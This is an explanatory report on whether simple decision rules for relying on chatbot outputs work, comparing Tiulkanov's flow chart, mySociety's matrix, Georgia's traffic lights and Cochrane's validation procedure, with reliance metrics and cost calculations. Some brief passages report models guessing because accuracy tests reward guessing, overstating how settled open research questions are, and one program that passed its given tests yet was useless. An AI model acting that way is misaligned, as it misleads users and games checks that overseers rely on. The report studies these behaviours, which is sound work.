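# Do simple rules for when to rely on AI outputs work?

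## What a triage rule is and what it means for one to work

A triage rule for generative AI is a short set of questions that a person answers to decide whether to use an AI output, check it first, or not use it. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Most of the rules concern large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules come as flow charts, traffic lights and short lists of questions. One widely shared flow chart, by the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov, ends in verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe". The term "triage" comes from medicine, where a nurse sorts arriving patients by urgency. Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether short rules of this kind help doctors and nurses make better decisions.

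An ordinary user might be a woman in Scotland who looks after her father and wants to know what financial support she can claim. She asks a chatbot and gets four paragraphs with amounts and conditions. If the chatbot has given her the rules for England, the answer will look no different from a correct one. She has seen a chart at work that sorts uses of AI into "safe" and "unsafe", and she has to decide whether to fill in a form based on the chatbot's answer.

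Her problem is realistic. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, some gave outdated information as current, and a few changed their answers from one day to the next.

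### Why fluent answers can be wrong

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this step pushes the model towards errors even when the text contains none. A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur throughout the text, but no pattern links people to their birthdays. If the text mentions a birthday once or never, the model can only produce a plausible date. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model gets roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong. Later training removes many such errors, but developers also choose between models using tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise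 a model's score but never lower it. On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini even though it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Missing facts explain only some errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) documents many errors in which the model combined the relevant facts wrongly, even though it got each one right when the researchers asked about it separately.

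Models now differ greatly in how often they guess, but a chart with a single branch for "AI" applies the same rule to all of them. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of hard factual questions, the most accurate model in autumn 2026 answered 68% correctly. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to get right. The lowest rate was 4%, for one version of Google's Gemini 4. Earlier in the year, the technology news site The Decoder reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

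### Sorting tasks and sorting outputs

Some rules sort tasks before anyone has asked the AI anything, for example by allowing brainstorming but not legal advice. Others sort finished answers, for example by whether the user can trace a figure to a source or confirm it from her own knowledge. One chart can contain questions of both kinds.

A rule about tasks treats all answers to the same kind of question alike, so it can separate right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that error rates differ between kinds of task. Suppose a chatbot gets nine in ten benefit questions right. If a chart marks benefit questions "unsafe", users lose nine good answers for every bad one they avoid, and if it marks them "safe", users get the bad one too. A rule about outputs could in principle pick out the bad answer, but only if users can see some sign of error in the answer or in a source outside it,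 and confident wording is not such a sign.

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, borrows from Fok and Weld a related distinction between two ways of grading people's use of AI. A person does well under outcome grading if she accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, and under strategy grading if she uses the AI where she can expect it to do better than she would. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, but outcome grading counts it as a failure on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Strategy grading is the fairer way to judge a single decision made under a task rule. Over many decisions the difference matters less, since a good strategy should produce better results on average.

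### Reliance and its failures

Reliance is acting on an AI output, in whole or in part. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is a behaviour, and so it differs from trust. If the carer distrusts the chatbot but copies its figure onto the form because the advice line has closed, she has relied on it.

Overreliance is relying on an output that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting, or never seeking, an output that would have been right and better than one's own answer. Appropriate reliance is relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself or heeding contrary evidence. It is one of several causes of overreliance. Someone who carefully checks an answer and still misses the mistake has overrelied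 without automation bias.

Researchers disagree about how to count cases under these definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing schemes. In 20 of the studies, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, then gave a final answer. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view and scored all eight by whether the final answer followed right advice and departed from wrong advice. Another ten followed *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), whose measure covers only the four cases in which the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. When both are right, nobody can tell whether a right final answer reflects the advice or the person's own view.

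The remaining two studies classified cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under this classification. Reported rates of overreliance from different experiments may therefore measure different things.

Schemmer and colleagues' measure seems the most informative of the three, but it requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. People seldom write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot, and often they consult it because they don't have one.

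### The rule as a classifier

Any triage rule, whatever its form, classifies outputs that are either right or wrong, so we can score it like a medical test. Both "check first" and "do not use" count as flagging an output, and "use" counts as letting it through. For example, if 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a rule might flag 80 of the wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right | Total |
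|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags it | 80 (error flagged) | 270 (false alarm) | 350 |
| Rule lets it through | 20 (missed error) | 630 (correctly cleared) | 650 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the rule flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of right outputs that it lets through, here 630 of 900, or 70%. A user sees only whether the rule flagged an output, and she wants to know how likely that output is to be wrong. Of the 650 outputs that the rule lets through, 20 are wrong, or 3.1%, compared with 10% of all outputs. Of the 350 that it flags, 270 are right, or 77%, so she would have to check 350 answers for a chance to find 80 errors.

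Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare rules. This rule gives the correct verdict on 710 of 1,000 outputs. A rule that labels every output "safe" would be correct on 900 but miss all 100 errors. Which rule is better for a user depends on how bad a missed error is for her compared with a needless check.

The figures also change when the AI improves. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the rule's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 16 wrong outputs and 294 right ones, so about 95% of its flags are false alarms. Of the 690 outputs it clears, 4 are wrong, or 0.6%, compared with 2% before sorting. A rule that was worth using with one model may therefore not be worth using with a later, more accurate one.

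### Three tests

A claim that a triage rule works could mean any of three things.

1. The rule sorts correctly: it flags most wrong outputs and clears most right ones.
2. Different users reach the same verdict with it.
3. People make better decisions with the rule than the same people make without one.

A rule can pass one of these and fail another. Users would agree almost perfectly on how to apply "Flag every answer of more than 300 words", but it might sort answers no better than chance. The question "could you verify this?" is more relevant, but users may apply it inconsistently because the verdict depends on each user's opinion of her own competence. Some disagreement is proper, since a pharmacist and a plumber ought to answer differently about a drug dose. But if two people with the same knowledge reach different verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong, however well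 the designer chose the questions.

Better decisions are the hardest to show, because someone still has to check the flagged output and recognise the error. Suppose the user's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs she recognises when she checks them, is 50%. In the example above, she then finds 40 of the 80 flagged errors and acts on the other 40, plus the 20 that the rule did not flag, for a total of 60. If she used to check nothing, she would have acted on all 100 without the rule, so it helps her considerably. A colleague with the same catch rate who used to check everything would have acted on only 50. With the rule, that colleague makes 650 fewer checks but acts on ten more errors. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so judging whether it improves decisions also requires knowing what people checked before.

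A test of a triage rule must compare people who use the rule with similar people who use the same AI without it. Passi and colleagues recommend a more practical test for reliance in general, which is whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. That is useful for judging a partnership, but a partnership can succeed because the AI is good, even if the rule contributes nothing. Final accuracy alone is an even weaker measure. Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it, but a participant who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

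### Long answers that are partly right

So far this report has treated an output as either right or wrong, but the carer's four paragraphs may contain twenty statements, nineteen of them true. Passi and colleagues note that most, if not all, research on appropriate reliance assumes that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that somebody already knows which. Both assumptions often fail for chatbot outputs.

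*U-Lens* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, notes that errors in long answers are spread over many small facts and that a single verdict on the whole answer does not capture them. If each of twenty statements had an independent 98% chance of being true, a third of such answers would contain at least one error. But the chances are not independent. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), researchers corrupted correct statements or repaired false ones early in an answer, then had the model regenerate a later statement. The new statement was more likely to be correct when more of the preceding text was correct. For a given average error rate, more answers are therefore free of errors than if errors were independent, and the rest contain more errors each.

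A rule's score then depends on what counts as a wrong output. A chart that flags every long answer will look good at catching errors if one false detail makes an output wrong, but it will seem to flag too many outputs if only serious errors count. Length also affects the person checking the output. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that participants were more likely to answer correctly despite a wrong AI output when that output was of medium length than when it was short or long. Length made only a modest difference when the AI was right.

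Scoring the person is no easier, because the carer might copy the amount from one paragraph, ignore the deadline in another and rewrite a third, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the output. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring, sentence by sentence, how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, and tracking whether people open the sources. But the remaining text only shows that the AI influenced the person, which is harmless where the text was right. Their proposal to plant known errors in controlled studies works better, because the experimenter can see whether a particular false statement ends up in the finished work.

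Planted errors will not represent every way an answer can mislead. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions that nobody had studied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made that clear. The answers made open questions sound partly settled and overstated what related papers had established. A reader who checked each fact in such an answer could accept most of them and still be misled.

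Ibrahim and colleagues would judge the result rather than the text, so a person has overrelied if she relied on the AI and did not get the outcome she wanted. This definition handles partly right answers well, but it makes the judgment depend partly on luck, since a claim for benefits can fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A narrower convention is to count an output as wrong when it would lead its user to a different decision from the one a correct answer would support. The carer's answer is then wrong if it leads her to apply for the wrong benefit, but not if it only gets the date of a statute wrong. Somebody must still establish what the right decision was, which is feasible for a benefit claim and much harder for advice about whether to change careers.

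## How the rules in circulation are built

### Tiulkanov's three questions

Tiulkanov drew his flow chart, "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?", in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI basics*, an Australian Catholic University guide for students, includes the whole chart as text.

The user first decides whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, the verdict is "safe". If it does, she decides whether she has the expertise to verify that the output is accurate, and then whether she is able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for any inaccuracies she misses. A "no" to either question leads to "unsafe". If she answers "yes" to both, the verdict is "possible to use ChatGPT", with an instruction to verify every word and sentence for accuracy and common sense.

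She can answer all three questions before typing anything, so the chart sorts tasks rather than finished answers. None of the questions concerns which model she is using or how well it does at this kind of task. When truth matters, no path ends in plain "use", so the chart flags every such output. For those outputs, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. In effect, the rule is "check everything you can check and leave the rest alone". An error that matters gets through only if she answers the first question wrongly or misses the error while checking.

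Both can easily happen. Suppose the carer asks for a list of benefits she might not have heard of. She is only brainstorming, so truth hardly seems to matter and the verdict is "safe". An hour later she gives up on one of the benefits because of a condition on the list, and now it matters a good deal whether that condition is true. Whether truth matters depends on how she later uses the output, which she may not know yet.

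A different problem is that "expertise" is ambiguous, so two people with the same knowledge could get different verdicts. The carer has no expertise in benefits law, which makes the chatbot "unsafe" for her. But she could check its figure against the official page for Scotland in a few minutes, and if that counts as expertise to verify, the verdict becomes "possible".

The carer's answer about responsibility doesn't affect whether the output is wrong. Answering may get her to think about consequences, and the mention of missed inaccuracies is a fair warning that checking sometimes fails. But if the form is wrong, she will bear the consequences whether or not she was willing to.

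### What happened to the chart as it spread

UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, reprinted the chart in its 2023 quick start guide to ChatGPT in higher education, and many universities took it from there. Université Paris 1's *Summary of the UNESCO ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence in higher education* (June 2023) recommended it as "useful". *ÉTICA* (2024), an annex from Spain's Universidad Miguel Hernández, credits both Tiulkanov and UNESCO. Tel Aviv University reproduces the chart, and Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy* offers it as a guide to whether to use AI at all, although Tiulkanov wrote it for ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Royal Roads University adds a note that the chart "isn't comprehensive" about the risks.

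Some adapters changed the verdicts. Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?* keeps the three questions but has only two outcomes, "you can use one" and "don't use one". In a version by Data7, a data science group at the University of Arizona, the last question is now whether the user understands her responsibility for errors, and a "yes" leads to "Safe to use GPT". Tiulkanov reserved "possible, but verify every word" for cases where a mistake could hurt someone. Both adaptations give a pharmacist who asks about a drug dose the same verdict as somebody who wants a limerick, and neither includes an instruction to check anything. The pharmacist has confirmed that she could verify the answer, but she might reasonably take Data7's "safe" to mean that she doesn't need to.

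*Safe use of AI Tools in a university environment* (Rouleau-Dick, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), from Åbo Akademi University in Finland, instead extends the chart with questions about whether the task involves personal, confidential or copyrighted data and whether the tool can handle such data lawfully. It also bans AI outright from grading and decision-making. It keeps the middle verdict but softens the demand to verify every word to "heightened attention" to inaccuracies.

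### Is the chart dangerously simple?

Peter Purgathofer, an informatics researcher at TU Wien, came across the chart within weeks and concluded that Tiulkanov had made it dangerously simple. "Safe" could refer to the user's privacy, and he thought ChatGPT was never safe in that sense because he expected OpenAI to exploit whatever people typed. "Safe" could also mean factually reliable, but then the chart works only if every output is either true or false. As a counterexample, he gave a song ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave hated. He also doubted that anyone can take "full" responsibility, and he objected that the chart leaves out the low-paid workers who cleaned the training data at some risk to their mental health.

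The privacy complaint is sound, because a user who pastes a colleague's medical history into a chatbot to get ideas for a birthday speech will reach "safe" at the first step. Rouleau-Dick and colleagues' two extra questions fix this. The song is a weaker counterexample. Truth doesn't matter for a song, so a user following the chart will reach "safe", which is harmless enough if the word only means that no false statement will mislead anyone. A letter of condolence or a piece of workplace advice would be a harder case for Tiulkanov, because either can do damage without containing a false statement.

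### Comparing the cost of making with the cost of checking

*How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool*, published in March 2026 by the British civic technology charity mySociety, gives a rule for choosing projects. The user estimates how hard it is to produce a solution without AI and how hard it is to verify that a solution is correct.

| | Producing a solution is cheap | Producing a solution is expensive |
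|---|---|---|
| Verifying it is cheap | Weak benefits, which may grow at scale | Significant benefits |
| Verifying it is expensive | Get a human to do it | Break down the verification problem |

Letter-writing falls in the first cell. Much coding falls under "significant benefits", because code is slow to write but a programmer can often see quickly whether it runs. mySociety's example of "get a human to do it" is LawTrace, a site that brings together legislative information in Taiwan. Its makers chose not to use AI because their users needed accuracy more than convenience. mySociety also points out that repairing a long AI-written report can take more work than writing one, and that people who write a report themselves do most of the checking as they go.

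The fourth cell is the most useful because it gives the user something to do besides accept or refuse. mySociety wanted lists of the members of parliamentary groups, which were spread across dozens of websites. It feared that a language model would invent MPs, and at first planned to ask volunteers to do the work. Instead, it wrote code to confirm that each name the model extracted appeared on the group's site. This check catches invented MPs with little effort, but it can't detect MPs the model left out.

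This matrix and Tiulkanov's chart can give the carer opposite answers. Working out her entitlement alone is slow and looking up one figure is quick, so the matrix puts her under "significant benefits", while a strict reading of "expertise" in the chart put her under "unsafe". The matrix seems more accurate here, provided she knows which page to check. If the chatbot has given her the English rules and she checks them against an English page, the check will be quick but will confirm the mistake. The matrix also leaves out how bad a mistake would be, except in the discussion of LawTrace.

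The computer scientist William Bowman proposed a similar rule in the same month, in *Against Vibes*. He was tired of people calling models "useful" when they couldn't tell him for what. Under his rule, usefulness depends on the effort of writing a prompt compared with doing the work directly, the effort of verifying the result compared with verifying one's own work, and how much the process matters, not just the product. A student who has a model do a standard programming exercise gets a working program but learns nothing, so the model is useless for that task however good its code is.

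He draws his examples from his own experience. He spent eight hours and several million tokens (the word fragments that models process) trying to get Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program he thought would take 300 to 400 lines. The program passed the tests he had given it but was still useless. By contrast, when he asked a model to install "that x11 fake gui thing", a package whose name he had forgotten, he recognised the right one-line command as soon as he saw it.

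Bowman's rule applies to a particular combination of task, user and model. He can check code in Racket, a language he knows well, but would rather write C himself than check a model's C. He also predicts that better models may make checking harder, since their remaining errors will be subtler and users will be less suspicious. This could be tested. He is less convincing on internet search, where he thinks a model's answer is wasted work if the user must then find credible sources to confirm it. An answer that names a benefit may save the carer most of the search, even if she trusts nothing else in it.

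### Lists and traffic lights

In December 2024, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, listed 15 situations in which to use AI and 5 in which not to in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The situations for using it include generating many ideas, work that an expert can assess quickly, and summaries in which errors would do little harm. The situations for avoiding it include learning something new, work that needs very high accuracy, and work in which the effort is the point.

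A task can match items both for and against using AI, and the list doesn't rank them. Mollick recommends AI when the user knows that it is better than the best human she can reach, as long as its failures won't make things worse. That might describe the carer's chatbot late at night, when the advice line is closed. But a benefits form also needs high accuracy, which is one of the list's reasons not to use AI. Mollick also recommends using AI for work that it does better than humans and not using it when it is bad. This is circular, because the user consulted the list to find out which tasks those are. He admits that no manual exists for this and recommends trial and error. He also warns that the list draws more on experience than on science and that readers shouldn't take it too seriously "except as inspiration".

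Public bodies tend to prefer colour-coded rules. The US state of Georgia's standard for its agencies, Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025), took effect in July 2025 and includes a traffic-light table. The table has a green, a yellow and a red entry for each of ten common uses. For legal analysis, staff may use AI to organise and summarise non-sensitive legal text (green), may go further only under legal staff's oversight (yellow), and may not use it to give legal advice or decide whether somebody has complied with the law (red).

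The colours therefore apply to ways of handling a task, which is more precise than marking all legal work red. But the boundary between green and yellow is blurred. Green allows staff to summarise meeting notes with AI, and yellow allows AI summaries "only after review by staff". The standard also requires qualified staff to review all AI content before any official use, so an official summary needs review under either colour.

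The scheme also changed when the authority summarised it. Georgia Technology Authority's *Red Light, Green Light* (2025) puts policy drafting under "use with care", while the standard's table puts brainstorming policy language under green, so employees will get different verdicts depending on which they read. The companion guidance, Georgia Technology Authority's *GS-25-001 Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI* (2025), adds questions for staff to consider, including whether all the information in a summary is accurate, but an employee who could answer that would not need a rule. The guidance leaves the choice of task to "common sense".

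Designers also disagree about what a rule should achieve. The *Decision Tree* from Alloprof, a Quebec organisation that supports students, advises people to limit their use of AI if they would struggle to do the task without it. In mySociety's matrix, that same struggle is a reason to use AI. Alloprof wants students to keep their skills, while mySociety wants projects finished, so which advice is correct depends on the goal.

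### Assessing the tool first

Guidance for American courts from the AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts sets out four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. To assign a level, legal professionals must understand either how the tool works or an independent, trusted evaluation of its risks. Few lawyers can understand how the tool works, so most can assign a level only if such an evaluation exists.

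Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has turned this idea into a procedure, which Flemyng explains to review teams in *Right tool, right job*. Before using a tool, a team checks its purpose, the data behind it, its validation, its usability and its licensing. Reasons to stop include having no published validation in a relevant setting, or having only the developer's own studies to support the performance claims.

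If a tool passes this stage, the team must still justify using it in their particular review. The current recommendation for every tool that uses a large language model is "proceed with mitigations", which means the team must either have people verify the outputs or run a validation study within the review.

Cochrane is running such a study, called CESAR, across roughly 15 review updates, with unusually explicit rules for dropping a tool. When a tool screens for relevant studies, its sensitivity is the share of them that it finds. The researchers drop the tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) is below 95%. A tool that finds 22 of 25 relevant studies, or 88%, stays in the trial because, with so few cases, the interval extends above 95%. If it finds 88 of 100, also 88%,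 the interval ends below 94% and the researchers drop it. For extracting data from studies, they stop using a tool if its rate of major errors is above 3%.

*GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews, contains a simpler version. At least two researchers review a random sample of the items, perhaps 5% to 20%, and agree on the right decisions. They then compare the tool's decisions with the agreed ones and measure how often the researchers disagreed with each other. Without the human disagreement rate, a tool that disagrees with one researcher on 10% of items might look poor even if a human colleague would have disagreed just as often.

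This replaces a guess about the AI with a measurement, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a team tests 5% of its 400 abstracts, the tool could get all 20 right and still have a true error rate as high as 14%. If the team tested 80 and the tool got them all right, that upper limit would fall to about 4%. The method also only suits people who do the same task many times, so it doesn't help the carer, who has just one question.

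### Which answers are facts and which are guesses

The table shows which matters a user or her organisation must consider under each rule.

| Rule | Stakes | Ability to check | Expertise | Responsibility | Data protection | AI's record on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiulkanov | Only whether truth matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rouleau-Dick and colleagues | Only whether truth matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
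| Alloprof | No | Willingness only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| mySociety | In the examples only | As a cost | No | No | No | No |
| Bowman | No | As a cost | Yes | No | No | As part of the costs |
| Mollick | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | From the user's own knowledge |
| Georgia Technology Authority | Yes | Review required | Yes, in the reviewer | Named reviewer | Yes | Annual audits by agencies |
| Flemyng | Rigour of the review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published or new validation |

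Some of these questions have factual answers that a user can look up, such as whether a document contains personal data, whether the state has approved a tool, or whether anyone has published an independent validation. Others require the user to make a promise, such as Tiulkanov's question about responsibility or Alloprof's about whether the student is prepared to check facts. A student who is prepared to check facts but has no idea how will still get Alloprof's "green light".

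For the remaining answers, the user has to guess what she will do with the output, how long a check would take, whether she would notice an error, and whether the AI is better than the people she could ask. Later evidence will show how good people are at some of these guesses. Answers about the AI's abilities also go out of date as models change.

Most of the factual questions are about privacy and permission. Even if users answer them consistently, their answers don't help determine whether an AI output is wrong. Validation is the exception because it is a matter of record and bears directly on accuracy. Of the rules in the table, only Cochrane's makes validation a condition of use.

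### How the rules were made, and whether anyone has tested them

Nearly all of these rules come from opinion and experience. Tiulkanov's chart is one lawyer's work. According to *New report* (2026), the report behind mySociety's matrix grew out of conferences, seminars and conversations, and its examples come largely from mySociety's own field. Georgia's technology authority wrote its standards and guidelines with an advisory council. Bowman reasoned from his own work as a programmer. In *SCAN*, Tsim and Gutoreva (2026) started from theories of learning and sorted tasks into four zones, from those AI can take over to those a person must keep, which they illustrate with office workers and students.

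Even Cochrane's thresholds rest on judgment. Flemyng reports that they came from a community survey, existing guidance and expert advice, and that the field has no agreed standard for "good enough". The difference is that data then determine whether a tool meets the thresholds. CESAR will show whether particular tools perform well enough, but not whether teams that follow Cochrane's procedure choose better tools than teams that don't.

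Nobody appears to have published a test of how well any of these rules works. There seems to be no study of how many wrong outputs Tiulkanov's chart flags in real use, or of how often two people with similar knowledge reach the same verdict with it. The same is true of the matrix, the list and the traffic lights. A small study may exist in an education or medical journal, but the chart has been in use for almost four years and the universities that recommend it cite none. In medicine, expert opinion of this kind would be the starting point for a rule, and testing would follow.

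Defenders of these rules usually argue that a crude rule is better than none. Rouleau-Dick and colleagues call their chart "simplified" in the abstract of *Safe use of AI tools in a university environment*, and Royal Roads University publishes Tiulkanov's chart with its warning attached. Even Purgathofer, who called the chart dangerous, ended by proposing a modified one. The defence is plausible for a student who would otherwise paste in an answer unread, since any question about checking might slow him down. It is much less plausible for a careful person who sees "safe" and stops checking, or who sees "unsafe" and turns to a worse source.

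How many users are of each kind has to be measured, and a first test would cost little. A university could give fifty students the chart and twenty tasks, with half using Tiulkanov's wording and half Data7's, and count how often each group decides to check the answer.

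## The calculation a rule stands in for

Counting how often students decide to check would show whether a chart's wording changes behaviour, but not which group chose better. Some checks waste time, and some outputs are so unreliable that even a check leaves too many errors. The usual standard for judging the choice is expected cost, the average cost if the person faced the same situation many times.

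### Accept, check or do it yourself

A person with an AI output in front of her can accept it, check it, or do the task herself. Five quantities determine which is cheapest:

- p is the chance that the output is right.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong output.
- c is the cost of checking.
- d is her catch rate, the share of errors she spots when she checks.
- D is the full expected cost of doing the task herself, including the cost of her own mistakes.

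The expected costs are then:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | (1 − p)L |
| Check | c + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dD] |
| Do it oneself | D |

If she checks, she spends c every time. When the output is wrong, she either misses the error and loses L, or catches it and has to do the task herself, which takes D.

Checking is cheaper than accepting when c + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dD] is less than (1 − p)L. Moving everything except c to the right-hand side gives a simple condition:

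(1 − p)d(L − D) > c

The left side is the chance that the output is wrong and she notices, multiplied by what noticing saves her. Noticing saves her L − D rather than L, because she still has to do the task.

Suppose the carer would lose £1,000 if she based her claim on a wrong answer, and checking an answer would take £20 of her time. Working through the official guidance alone would take £40 of her time and leave a one in ten chance of the same £1,000 mistake, so D is £140. The table shows her costs for two levels of AI accuracy and two catch rates.

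| Chance the output is right | Accept | Check, catching 60% | Check, catching 20% | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £50 | £44.20 | £61.40 | £140 |
| 80% | £200 | £116.80 | £185.60 | £140 |

If she catches 60% of errors, she should check in both cases. If she catches only 20%, she should accept the answer when the AI is right 95% of the time and do the task herself when it is right 80% of the time. At that lower catch rate, checking the more accurate AI's answer would cost her £20 and save her an average of £8.60.

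When the catch rate is low, checking is the best action only for a narrow range of p. At a catch rate of 60%, that range is about 75% to 96%. At 20%, it is about 85% to 88%, and below about 17%, checking is never the best action.

The formulas leave out false alarms, in which she rejects a correct answer after checking it and does the task unnecessarily. If she did this with one in ten correct answers, checking would cost an extra £13.30 at p = 95%. With a catch rate of 60%, the total would be £57.50, and accepting would become the better choice.

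### What a chart about stakes and checking leaves out

Tiulkanov's chart roughly covers L and d. mySociety's matrix covers c and the effort part of D. Neither covers how likely the output is to be right, or how often the user would get the task wrong without the AI.

Leaving out p does no harm when the best action is the same for every plausible value of p. If L is smaller than D, accepting is always cheapest, because even a certain error would cost less than doing the task. Tiulkanov's "safe" verdict for tasks where truth doesn't matter is therefore correct however bad the AI is. The carer with a 60% catch rate doesn't need to know p precisely either, because checking is her best choice whether the chatbot is right 80% or 95% of the time. With a 20% catch rate, believing the
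figure is 95% when it is really 80% would lead her to accept the answer, at an expected cost of £200 instead of £140.

The omissions matter most when the stakes are high, which is also when charts tend to be strictest. Suppose a shopkeeper has a tax question on which a mistake would cost £100,000. The chatbot is right 95% of the time, and he would be right 90% of the time after £40 worth of reading. The expected cost is £5,000 if he accepts the chatbot's answer and £10,040 if he does the work himself. If he checks the answer, it is about £2,320 if he catches 60% of errors and about £4,120 if he catches only 20%. If he followed a chart that labels the chatbot "unsafe" because he lacks expertise, he would do the work himself, which is the most expensive of the three options.

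He could also hire an accountant. If she charged £500 and made such a mistake once in a hundred cases, the cost without AI would fall to £1,500, and "don't use the chatbot" would be good advice. As the stakes grow, the time spent matters less, and the choice depends mainly on how often each option leads to an error. The label "unsafe" leaves out how good the alternative is. Mollick's list does better on this point because it compares the AI with the best human the user can reach.

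### Using AI too often, or in the wrong cases

When people lose money by following bad outputs, an organisation may conclude that they rely on AI too much and tell them to rely on it less. That helps only if the amount of reliance is the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relying on AI too much or too little from failing to tell good outputs from bad ones.

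They simplify the choice to two options. A person has her own answer, sees the AI's, and picks one. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she picks the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues compare her results with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who picks the answer with the better expected result in each case, given everything visible.
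- A constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

The difference between the two benchmarks is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the baseline.

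Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them and the person in the other 30. Always following the AI gives 70 right answers. If the visible information is good enough to identify every error, an ideal decision-maker follows the AI in exactly the 70 cases where it is right and gets all 100 right. Anna follows it in 80 cases, including all 70 in which it is right. She gets 90 right, and her 10 errors all come from relying on the AI slightly too much. Ben follows it in 70 cases, which is the ideal number, but he picks them at random. On average he gets 58 right, which is worse than always following the AI. Telling Ben to trust the AI less, or more, would not address his problem, which is how he chooses the cases.

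Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice had not improved results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

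In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have worked better than what they did in every condition. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers, so a rule for choosing between them and the AI's could hardly have helped.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some participants made their own prediction before they saw the AI's. They lost less from relying on the AI too much or too little than participants who saw its prediction straight away, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Predicting first seems to have moved people closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI without helping them choose which cases to rely on it for.

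The benchmark is demanding because almost every hotel review or exam question is unique. The main calculation therefore comes close to giving the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance, which inflates the apparent room for improvement. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Their framework also doesn't cover cases where the person checks the AI's answer or partly rewrites it. They concede that a measure aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

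Still, the distinction is useful for judging a triage rule. A general instruction to be careful can change how often people follow the AI, but to reduce discrimination loss, a rule has to be based on something that differs between right and wrong outputs.

### Good on average

A user can supply the missing p by looking up the AI's average accuracy, but even an exactly correct average can be a poor guide to a particular question.

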